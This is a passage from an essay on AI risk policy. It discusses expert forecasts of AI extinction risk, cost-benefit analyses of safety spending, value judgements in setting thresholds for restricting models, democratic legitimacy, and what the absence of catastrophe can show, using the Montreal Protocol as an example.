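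Selection may affect expert surveys too, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it. A government would need to know which explanation is right to decide whose estimate to use, and the survey can't settle that.

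Estimates can also depend on how the question is worded. According to a comment on the tournament announcement, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts probably react less strongly because they have thought about the question before. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

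Asking AI systems doesn't resolve the disagreement, although their answers vary less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models were trained on much the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10 per cent is right.

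### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no such number can justify a restriction on AI development. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason, whereas someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't, because people can ignore the odds. In a liberal democracy, the government's reason shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which is close to Estlund's requirement for justifying coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the duty to give a reason especially strong when a policy burdens some people more than others, for instance when a government forbids companies to release models that anyone can download.

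Narayanan and Kapoor consider three kinds of reason a forecaster might give for an estimate. One is past experience. A car insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for drivers the choice makes only a modest difference. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

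A theory could be another reason to trust an estimate. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they have records of thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause such a catastrophe. With AI, the unknowns are future technology and how governments will respond to it, and there is no comparable theory for predicting either.

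Forecasters are left to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or less. They had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few participants changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record is not a reason to trust someone's estimates of small risks, because ordinary records can't be used to tell who exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score. If the true probabilities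 are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, only one event in a hundred falls below 1 per cent, and even there the mistake barely changes the second forecaster's score, so random variation in all the other scores hides it. If the second forecaster's lowest forecast is ε, the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

This calculation is a weaker objection than it seems, because it mixes rare events with common ones. Suppose someone assigns a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1 per cent were right, about three of the events would be expected to happen, and there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none did. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore show that someone greatly exaggerates small risks. They couldn't show that someone who judges the risks of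 floods and plane crashes well also judges the risk of extinction by AI well, so the remaining objection is the missing reference class.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, only vaguer ones. Anyone who calls a restriction unnecessary has some view of how large the danger is. Defenders add that governments have to plan for nuclear escalation even though it has few useful precedents. They also argue that numbers help people see what would change their minds. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million might agree with someone who puts it at 10 per cent that an AI-enabled attack that shut down the US power grid for a day would be bad news. But if the attack happened, the first person would have to revise their estimate much more, because the second had expected something like it.

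This is a good argument for using numbers in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, because they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. They object that a software company has no reason to accept a restriction based on a number without a justification.

A reader of the essay made a stronger point in a comment, that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident that a restriction would raise it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also ensure that their policies help if the risk is high. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, even argues that people with no reason to favour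 one answer over another should assign disaster a higher probability than one might at first suppose.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, so a government that knows nothing about the risk should leave developers alone. Whether that is fair depends on whether needless restrictions are worse than a failure to impose necessary ones, since people who die in a disaster lose their freedom too. But the burden of proof doesn't support their claim that restrictions would increase the risk, which needs evidence like any other forecast.

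By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts either group should trust superforecasters more. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at only 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. But forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to their views on existential risk, so the results don't show whose estimate of extinction to believe, and on that point they support Narayanan and Kapoor.

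Forecasters have done better on questions about laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After participants saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an epidemic moved noticeably closer together. So people with different outlooks sometimes converge when they have an experiment to learn from, which the argument about extinction lacked.

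The objection also has less force against the limit on GPT-5.6, because the government was worried about cyberattacks, which do have a reference class. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. Officials could present the tests and past attacks that make them think a delay prevents enough damage to justify it, and OpenAI could dispute every step. Narayanan and Kapoor want this kind of justification, and it doesn't require anyone to know the exact probability.

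### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley look for a justification for this spending that citizens in a democracy could accept. They address longtermists, who are particularly concerned with how humanity's distant future goes. Many longtermists want to prevent extinction mainly so that an enormous number of future people can live happy lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today, including cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in risk. A government that tried this would lose most of its supporters.

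One proposal is to use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, often from the extra wages employers have to pay for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Since the figure reflects what citizens want for themselves, the policies it supports shouldn't require them to pay much more than is in their own interest.

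Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, including 10 per cent for AI, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. They then assume a package of measures that costs $400 billion and lowers the chance over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

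1. At least five ninths of humanity would die in the catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. For 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

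The package's benefit therefore exceeds its cost by $246 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of the steps. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 per cent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit would be over twenty times the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

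The reduction of 0.1 points is the weakest part of the calculation. Out of 1.85 per cent, it amounts to an f of about 5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley don't measure it. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That is plausible, but if the true figure were one in two thousand, the benefit in the cautious version of the calculation would be $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

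The package also has little to do with restricting AI. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. They have a second argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 seem to happen about once a century, and preventing even a fifth of them would justify the cost of the measures. No similar argument is available for AI takeover, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative.

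When they call a policy democratically acceptable, they mean that a democratic government could adopt it and keep it. This is a prediction about support, so it concerns perceived legitimacy more than normative legitimacy. Basing the value of safety on citizens' own choices adds a little input legitimacy to an argument about results, but it wouldn't by itself authorise officials to act. A network defender who lost access to GPT-5.6 might also object that the average American's willingness to pay for safety doesn't explain why this particular burden fell on them.

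### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's economic output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the population. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

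How much a government should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the risk that remains after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of it that money can remove, and α describes how quickly money removes that share. In the notation used above, f is φ(1 − e^(−αx)), so each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones's baseline has a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, of which money can remove at most half. Spending one year's output would remove half of that removable risk. He gives no weight to future generations.

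On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. That share of output is several times what the United States spends on defence. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best share falls to 8.3 per cent, and if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 per cent. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5 per cent.

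Jones doesn't claim to know these parameters, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent and a removable share between 0 and 100 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, usually because the danger was small and money did little to reduce it. As a rough rule, the government should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is less than 1: the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output, the number of years available, and the share of that risk one year's output would remove. In the baseline the product is 0.6 × 10 × 0.5, or 3. If money were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

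Jones's model also leaves out two ways a policy can do harm. It assumes that spending never raises the risk, so it excludes policies that backfire. It also counts only the money spent, whereas banning an AI model may delay medicines or leave hospitals without a tool. Jones's results are therefore a better argument for funding safety research than for holding back AI models.

On Jones's baseline, the $100 billion policy, which would cost about 0.35 per cent of a year's American output, would have an f of roughly 0.12 per cent, meaning it would remove that share of the danger. Its benefits would exceed its cost by about $22 billion using the tournament experts' 3 per cent estimate of the danger, but fall short by about $85 billion using the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. The answers that Saeri and colleagues collected imply an f of 44 per cent for a vaguely described set of efforts, more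 than three hundred times as much. A government that believed even a fiftieth of that figure could approve the policy on either estimate of the danger. If it believed Jones's baseline instead, it would first have to decide whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters.

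## Value judgements inside technical decisions

Even if everyone agreed on the chance that a new AI model would cause a disaster, someone would still have to decide how high that chance must be before the government restricts the model. A lower threshold stops more dangerous models but also holds back more harmless ones. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Inductive risk matters for the argument that good results make expert-driven policy legitimate, because whoever sets the threshold decides which harms are worse, and expertise in AI gives no one special authority to make that judgement.

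### How much proof is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, he argues, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist who declares that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs to be much surer than an inspector who passes a batch of belt buckles.

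Statisticians make the same choice when they pick a significance level. At the common 5 per cent level, about one in twenty tests of a useless drug will wrongly suggest that it works. Researchers could use 1 per cent instead, but they would miss more drugs that work. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

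With the same evidence, people can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more real cases, and vice versa. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks, because sending home a patient who is having one would be much worse. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Officials who review AI models have to decide whether to accept more false alarms, as the doctors do, or more missed dangers, as the courts do, and they can't settle that by testing the models.

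### A threshold for restricting a model

Let p be the chance that a model would cause a disaster if its developer released it, C the loss from a needless restriction, and L the loss from a wrongful release. The table shows how much worse each decision is than the right one.

| | The model would cause a disaster (chance p) | The model would be harmless (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | 0 | C |
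| **Release** | L | 0 |

Restricting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and releasing has one of p × L. Restricting is therefore better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

If a wrongful release does 99 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the threshold for restriction is 1 per cent. If it does 9 times as much, the threshold is 10 per cent. An official who sets the threshold at 1 per cent is in effect willing to accept 99 needless restrictions to avoid one wrongful release.

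Suppose a government's testers and a developer agree that a model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack on hospitals, that the attack would kill 100 people, and that restricting the model would cost $20 million. The testers value a life at $10 million, so they put the damage at $1 billion. A wrongful release would cause that damage but save the $20 million, so L is $980 million, or 49 times C, and the threshold is 2 per cent. The developer values a life at $2 million, so L is $180 million, or 9 times C, and the threshold is 10 per cent. The testers would restrict the model and the developer would release it, although they make the same predictions.

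The ratio of L to C depends partly on facts, such as how many patients an attack would kill and how many sales a delay would cost. But the two sides cannot determine how much money to give up to save a life by learning more about the model. They might also disagree about whether a death from an attack is worse than a death from a delayed treatment, and the testers know no more about that than the developer or a nurse does.

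### Leaving the choice to others

Perhaps experts could avoid such judgements by reporting only the probability. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability may be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a child. A scientist who simply declared the batch safe or unsafe would fail either the doctor or the vet, whereas both can use the probability.

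For AI, this would mean that testers report p and elected politicians supply the ratio of L to C. Politicians would also have to choose a rule for combining the two. The formula above uses averages, but Jeffrey discusses a more cautious rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government following this rule would restrict a model whenever L was larger than C, even if the chance of disaster was one in a million. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy, but he conceded that great caution is sometimes wise and that he couldn't say exactly when.

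His division of labour suits the UK AI Security Institute, which only advises. The EU's AI Office can't use it to avoid value judgements, because ordering a model off the market means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.

Even advisers who only report probabilities have trouble keeping values out. Rudner had already argued that anyone who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that the difficulty might be fatal to his view. Douglas argues that estimating the uncertainty doesn't remove the value judgement, because the estimate may also be wrong and somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. Often nobody can make a precise estimate anyway. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some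 rare cancers to a degree that nobody knows precisely.

Her best example concerns how researchers classify data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none at all, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling the doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer and may lead to rules that are too weak, while calling them cancerous may lead to needless regulation. Researchers faced the choice between these errors when they classified the slides, before anyone had a probability to report. A re-evaluation sponsored by industry found less cancer, and Maine weakened its water-quality standards as a result.

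AI testers also have to classify borderline results. Suppose a model attempts 200 attacks in a test. It completes 6, and in another 10 it gets far enough that a skilled criminal could finish the attack. The success rate is 3 per cent if the testers count only complete attacks and 8 per cent if they count both kinds. If politicians have set a limit of 5 per cent, the testers' choice of what to count determines whether the model goes on sale. OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about the parts of an attack that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

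In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion as it applies to people who advise governments. She argues that they have to make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons.

Jeffrey's advice is still worth following. The testers could report both 3 and 8 per cent and describe the ten doubtful attacks, so that the politicians could see how much depends on them. The politicians still wouldn't see other choices, such as which attacks the testers thought of trying. But they would make more of the decision themselves than if they had received only a single number or the word "safe". Rudner himself thought that scientists are more objective when they are precise about their value judgements than when they refuse to notice them.

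### How much democratic input an expert body needs

If experts can't avoid value judgements, the public has a claim to influence those judgements. Fjørtoft (2023) argues in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that a body with more inductive risk needs more democratic value input to be legitimate. Inductive risk increases with the uncertainty of the body's judgements and the consequences of its errors. Those consequences depend on how serious the subject is and how much power the body has over it, so an advisory body generally needs less input than one that makes decisions.

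Fjørtoft wants people's values to affect how experts weigh the two kinds of error, but he doesn't want people to vote on factual questions such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Douglas suggests that scientists use their own values to weigh the errors, which Fjørtoft finds too haphazard for a public institution. Following the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, he would have experts use the values of the public and its representatives, which a survey, a referendum or a citizens' forum could identify. Schroeder would filter out values such as racism and correct those that rest on false beliefs. A government could ask a citizens' panel how many needless two-week delays it would accept to prevent one attack that shut down hospitals. If the panel said 99, the threshold for a delay would be 1 per cent.

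Where inductive risk is low, Fjørtoft thinks it may be enough for experts to be open about their value judgements. He treats central banks as a medium-risk case and Frontex, the EU's border agency, as a high-risk one, because its migration forecasts are very uncertain and its mistakes can harm migrants. He concludes that Frontex needs strong channels for public values, in its analysis as well as its operations. He doesn't discuss AI, but the table gives a rough idea of where some AI bodies would fall.

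| Body and task | Uncertainty | Consequences of error | Input needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services, collecting incident reports | Low | Limited | Little |
| UK AI Security Institute, advising on cyberattacks | Medium | Serious, but ministers decide | Some |
| US review of new models | High | Serious, because developers in practice wait for approval | Much |
| EU AI Office, judging how well developers control large-scale risks | High | Serious, because it can impose fines and withdraw models | Much |

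Fjørtoft would rate each institution by its average inductive risk. That seems too coarse for the AI Office, which may both check whether a company has named a manager responsible for risk and judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The AI Office needs much more help from the public with the second task than with the first, so it would make more sense to rate the tasks separately.

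Føllesdal and Hix, who otherwise wanted more political competition in the EU, thought that product safety might be best left to experts once politicians had set the standards. Fjørtoft points out that regulators have reached opposite conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate, so experts have choices to make even in product safety. A law that requires developers to reduce large-scale risks, as the AI Act does, leaves open how many needless restrictions are worth accepting to prevent one disaster. Parliament could make the delegation more precise by writing a threshold into the law, but testers would still have to decide whether a partly completed attack counts. Fjørtoft therefore thinks experts have to know the public's values while they work, because it isn't enough for politicians to step in after the experts have settled the facts.

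Fjørtoft leaves open how they should learn them, and how low a body's inductive risk must be before it can do without them. A reviewer of his article objected that judging a body's inductive risk is itself uncertain. He replies that he is offering a way to evaluate institutions and doesn't expect officials to apply it directly. But the evaluation will change nothing unless somebody acts on it, and an agency that rated its own uncertainty as low would excuse itself from consulting anyone.

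### When mistakes would be catastrophic

Many people would say that if an error could kill thousands, it is even more important to leave the decision to those least likely to make one. Fjørtoft considers this objection using the example of nuclear policy, which few people would want to settle by referendum.

Fjørtoft replies that the objection confuses independence with freedom from values. Danger may justify protecting experts from politicians who want a particular answer, but protected experts still have to weigh one error against the other. An AI board could refuse to let a minister change its estimate of p and still take its ratio of L to C from Congress. He sees no trade-off here between public values and accuracy, because the values don't affect what the experts believe about the model.

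This answer is good in principle, and high stakes strengthen it. When L is enormous the threshold is tiny, and experts are least reliable at estimating tiny probabilities, so more of the decision depends on how they treat doubtful evidence. In practice, however, the people who convey the public's values to experts may also pressure them about the facts. White House officials who ask the American centre's staff for informal reports might be explaining what voters care about or hinting at the result they want. A government could reduce this danger by publishing its ratio before the tests begin. A minister who wanted a model released would then have to change the ratio in public, which is harder than privately pressuring the testers.

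### Citizens and foreigners

The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses officials count. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would do $1 billion of damage to American hospitals. Restricting the model would cost Americans $20 million and foreign users $80 million. If the American government counts only Americans, the threshold is 2 per cent and it should restrict the model. If it counts everyone, the restriction costs $100 million, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, and the government should not restrict the model.

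Counting only citizens can also make a government too lax. Suppose instead that the restriction would cost foreigners nothing and that $900 million of the damage would fall on hospitals abroad. If the American government ignored foreigners, it would restrict the model only if the chance of disaster exceeded 20 per cent, but counting them would lower that threshold to 2 per cent.

Scharpf worried about this mismatch between those who decide and those affected when he wrote about German interest rates and French jobs. In his account, output legitimacy requires a community with a shared identity, because the community defines whose common interests can justify a sacrifice. On that view, an American programmer might owe it to other Americans to go without a model for two weeks, but a French programmer would not. The French programmer's losses may still matter morally, but the account offers the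 French programmer no reason to accept the American government's decision as binding.

Giving foreigners a vote may not provide that reason either. Scharpf quotes a thought experiment by the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Germany annexes Denmark and gives the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would hardly feel that they were still governing themselves. Every country outvoted in a world parliament on AI models might react in much the same way.

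Governments can negotiate instead. In an example adapted from Scharpf, three countries want to delay dangerous models by 10, 30 and 50 days, and without an agreement there will be no delay. Each country's loss is the difference in days between the actual delay and the one it wanted. The total loss is 90 without an agreement, 60 with a 10-day delay and 40 with a 30-day delay. Thirty days is the best result overall, but the country that wanted 10 would be worse off than with no agreement, so the other two have to compensate it, perhaps with a trade concession.

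Negotiation between governments takes account of foreigners but somewhat weakens democracy at home. Negotiators have to trust one another enough to reveal what they really want, which they will rarely do in public, and each parliament can then only accept or reject the agreement. Governments are then tempted to tell voters that they did their best in difficult circumstances and that more public control would only have hindered them. Scharpf calls such arguments "paternalistic and technocratic".

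### Future people and existential risk

People who haven't been born yet can't vote or negotiate, and counting them can greatly change the threshold for restricting an AI model. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a low estimate that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth. Suppose that restricting a model would cause 10,000 deaths by delaying new medicines, and that the model might cause human extinction. If officials count only the 8 billion people alive today, they should restrict the model if the chance of extinction is above one in 800,000. If they also count the 10 quadrillion, the threshold falls to about one in a trillion, and almost any suspicion that the model could cause extinction would justify letting 10,000 people die.

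The same reasoning can favour release. Some philosophers hope that technology will eventually give an enormous number of people much better lives than anyone has today. For them, a permanent ban on advanced AI might lose most of the future's value, so C would be huge too. The threshold would then depend on the ratio of two huge numbers that nobody can check.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who themselves study global catastrophes, object to the influence of what they call the techno-utopian approach on research into existential risk. This approach holds that people should try to overcome their biological limits and produce as much total well-being as possible, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat of extinction or of permanent damage to the potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp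 reply that nobody can identify such a threat without deciding which futures are desirable. On Bostrom's view, as they read it, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, even though many people might like to live in such a world.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's values are unusual as well as hidden. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of the money. They concede that an unrepresentative view can still be right. Their figures don't show what the staff of the AI Office or the American centre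 believe, but they are a reason to ask those officials about their values.

Their other main worry is that the response to a risk may itself do harm. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. That doesn't prove that the powers caused deaths, since governments that are coping badly may use more of them. But a loss of freedom still belongs in C, and officials who measure C by lost sales will leave it out.

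Public values might lead to stricter limits on AI than experts would choose. Cremer and Kemp complain that existential risk researchers dismiss bans and moratoria as unrealistic and prefer to develop dangerous technologies carefully. The two want a more diverse group of researchers in the field and would have assemblies of ordinary citizens consider policy recommendations. They would also study the likelihood of catastrophes separately from which futures are good. This would make the definitions clearer, though they accept that risk analysis will always involve some values.

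### Replies from effective altruists

Many researchers on existential risk belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. When Cremer and Kemp (2021) first released their paper, Cremer wrote in a post on the movement's forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication because they feared offending funders. In the replies, the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to help fund such criticism, and several grantmakers said they welcomed it too.

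Others attacked the paper's arguments. A commenter called Rubi thought that it covered too much and ignored obvious replies, including the difficulty of giving future generations a place in democracy. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions and couldn't deal with every objection. That is a fair reply, but the objection about future generations is serious for anyone who wants citizens to set the threshold. An assembly contains only living people, who may care about their grandchildren but could give too little weight to people born in 300 years, who have no way to object.

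Another commenter thought the paper unfair to Bostrom, who had discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to survive if technology made the destruction of civilisation extremely likely. Bostrom hadn't claimed that technology did so, and he had described the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that what mattered was how readers would take it. Both points seem right. Bostrom may not have recommended such surveillance for today's world, but a government that wanted it could still quote him.

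Cremer and Kemp also wrote that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. A critic replied that nearly half of all children would die in such a future. People who disagree about the ideal society may well agree that those deaths would be bad, so members of an assembly could change their values once they heard what a choice would involve. This supports Schroeder's idea of correcting values that rest on false beliefs, although whoever corrects them gains some power over the result.

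Cremer also wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies and give members more control over grants. One critic answered, in a post listed by the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), that the community doesn't own its donors' money. Donors can presumably choose which research they pay for, but this doesn't entitle them or the researchers to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

The hardest practical objection concerned bans. Cremer and Kemp think governments could stop some dangerous technologies, but they distrust strong global authorities. A commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a useful technology without such an authority. A treaty might be enough, but someone would have to check that each country complied. A citizens' assembly considering a ban on some kind of AI would therefore also have to consider what inspectors could search,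 and count the loss of privacy as part of C.

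## What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Suppose a citizens' assembly sets a risk threshold, testers estimate how dangerous each model is, and officials hold back the models above the threshold. Ten years pass without a disaster. The officials say that their policy worked, and the developers say that there was never any danger. The absence of a disaster is consistent with both explanations. Nobody can observe averted harm directly, so estimating it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the government had done nothing.

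### Ten quiet years

Years without a catastrophe are still some evidence that a policy works. We can calculate how much with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent if the policy is useless and 1 per cent if it works. Each year without a catastrophe then multiplies the odds that the policy works by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.

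1. If the policy works, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 per cent.
2. If it is useless, the chance is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 81.7 per cent.
3. Ten quiet years are therefore about 1.11 times as likely if the policy works.
4. Someone who began with even odds should now have odds of 1.11 to 1, which is a probability of about 53 per cent.

People who disagreed at the start will still disagree. Someone who gave the policy a 90 per cent chance of working should move to 91 per cent, and someone who gave it 10 per cent should move to 11. It would take about 227 years without a catastrophe to move from even odds that the policy works to odds of 10 to 1. A catastrophe is twice as likely if the policy is useless, so one would offset the evidence from about 68 quiet years.

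The calculation also leaves out the developers' explanation, that there was no danger to begin with. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the policy works, that it is useless and that the danger doesn't exist. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probabilities are about 33, 30 and 37 per cent. After 227 years, they are about 9, 1 and 90 per cent. The odds that the policy works rather than being useless have then reached 10 to 1, as before, but this person now thinks the policy was probably unnecessary, so a long record without a catastrophe can weaken the case for the body responsible for the policy.

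If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to record a failure, so anyone who looks back will see only years without a catastrophe, whether or not the policy works. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it can make people underestimate such dangers. Others think that survival is still evidence, and can cite the philosopher John Leslie's example of a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, but may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If this reply is right, ten years without extinction favour the policy by 1.11 to 1, as in the calculation; otherwise, they are no evidence of whether it works.

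### The ozone layer without a treaty

People sometimes know quite well what a policy prevented. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. These chemicals release chlorine and bromine high in the atmosphere, where they destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists cannot observe an Earth without the treaty, but they understand the chemistry well enough to simulate one.

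*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) compares two runs of the same atmospheric model, both using the actual weather from 1979 to 2013. The first run used the measured amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals. The second simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of those chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year after 1987. The first run closely matched satellite measurements of ozone, which is a good reason to trust the second.

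The two runs differed most near the poles. In early 2011 the lowest ozone reading over the Arctic was about 230 Dobson units, a measure of how much ozone lies overhead. Scientists define an ozone hole as an area where the reading is below 220. Without the treaty, the Arctic reading would have fallen below 120, creating a deep ozone hole. By 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger. Sunburn-causing radiation would have been 8 to 12 per cent higher in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14 per cent higher in Britain.

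Ground measurements are consistent with this. McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, found that peak ultraviolet levels at clean-air sites had stayed about constant for some twenty years. In models without the treaty, those levels rose by roughly 20 per cent at middle latitudes. The constant levels are evidence for the treaty because the chemistry predicts a rise without it. Without that prediction, they would prove as little as a decade without a catastrophe does.

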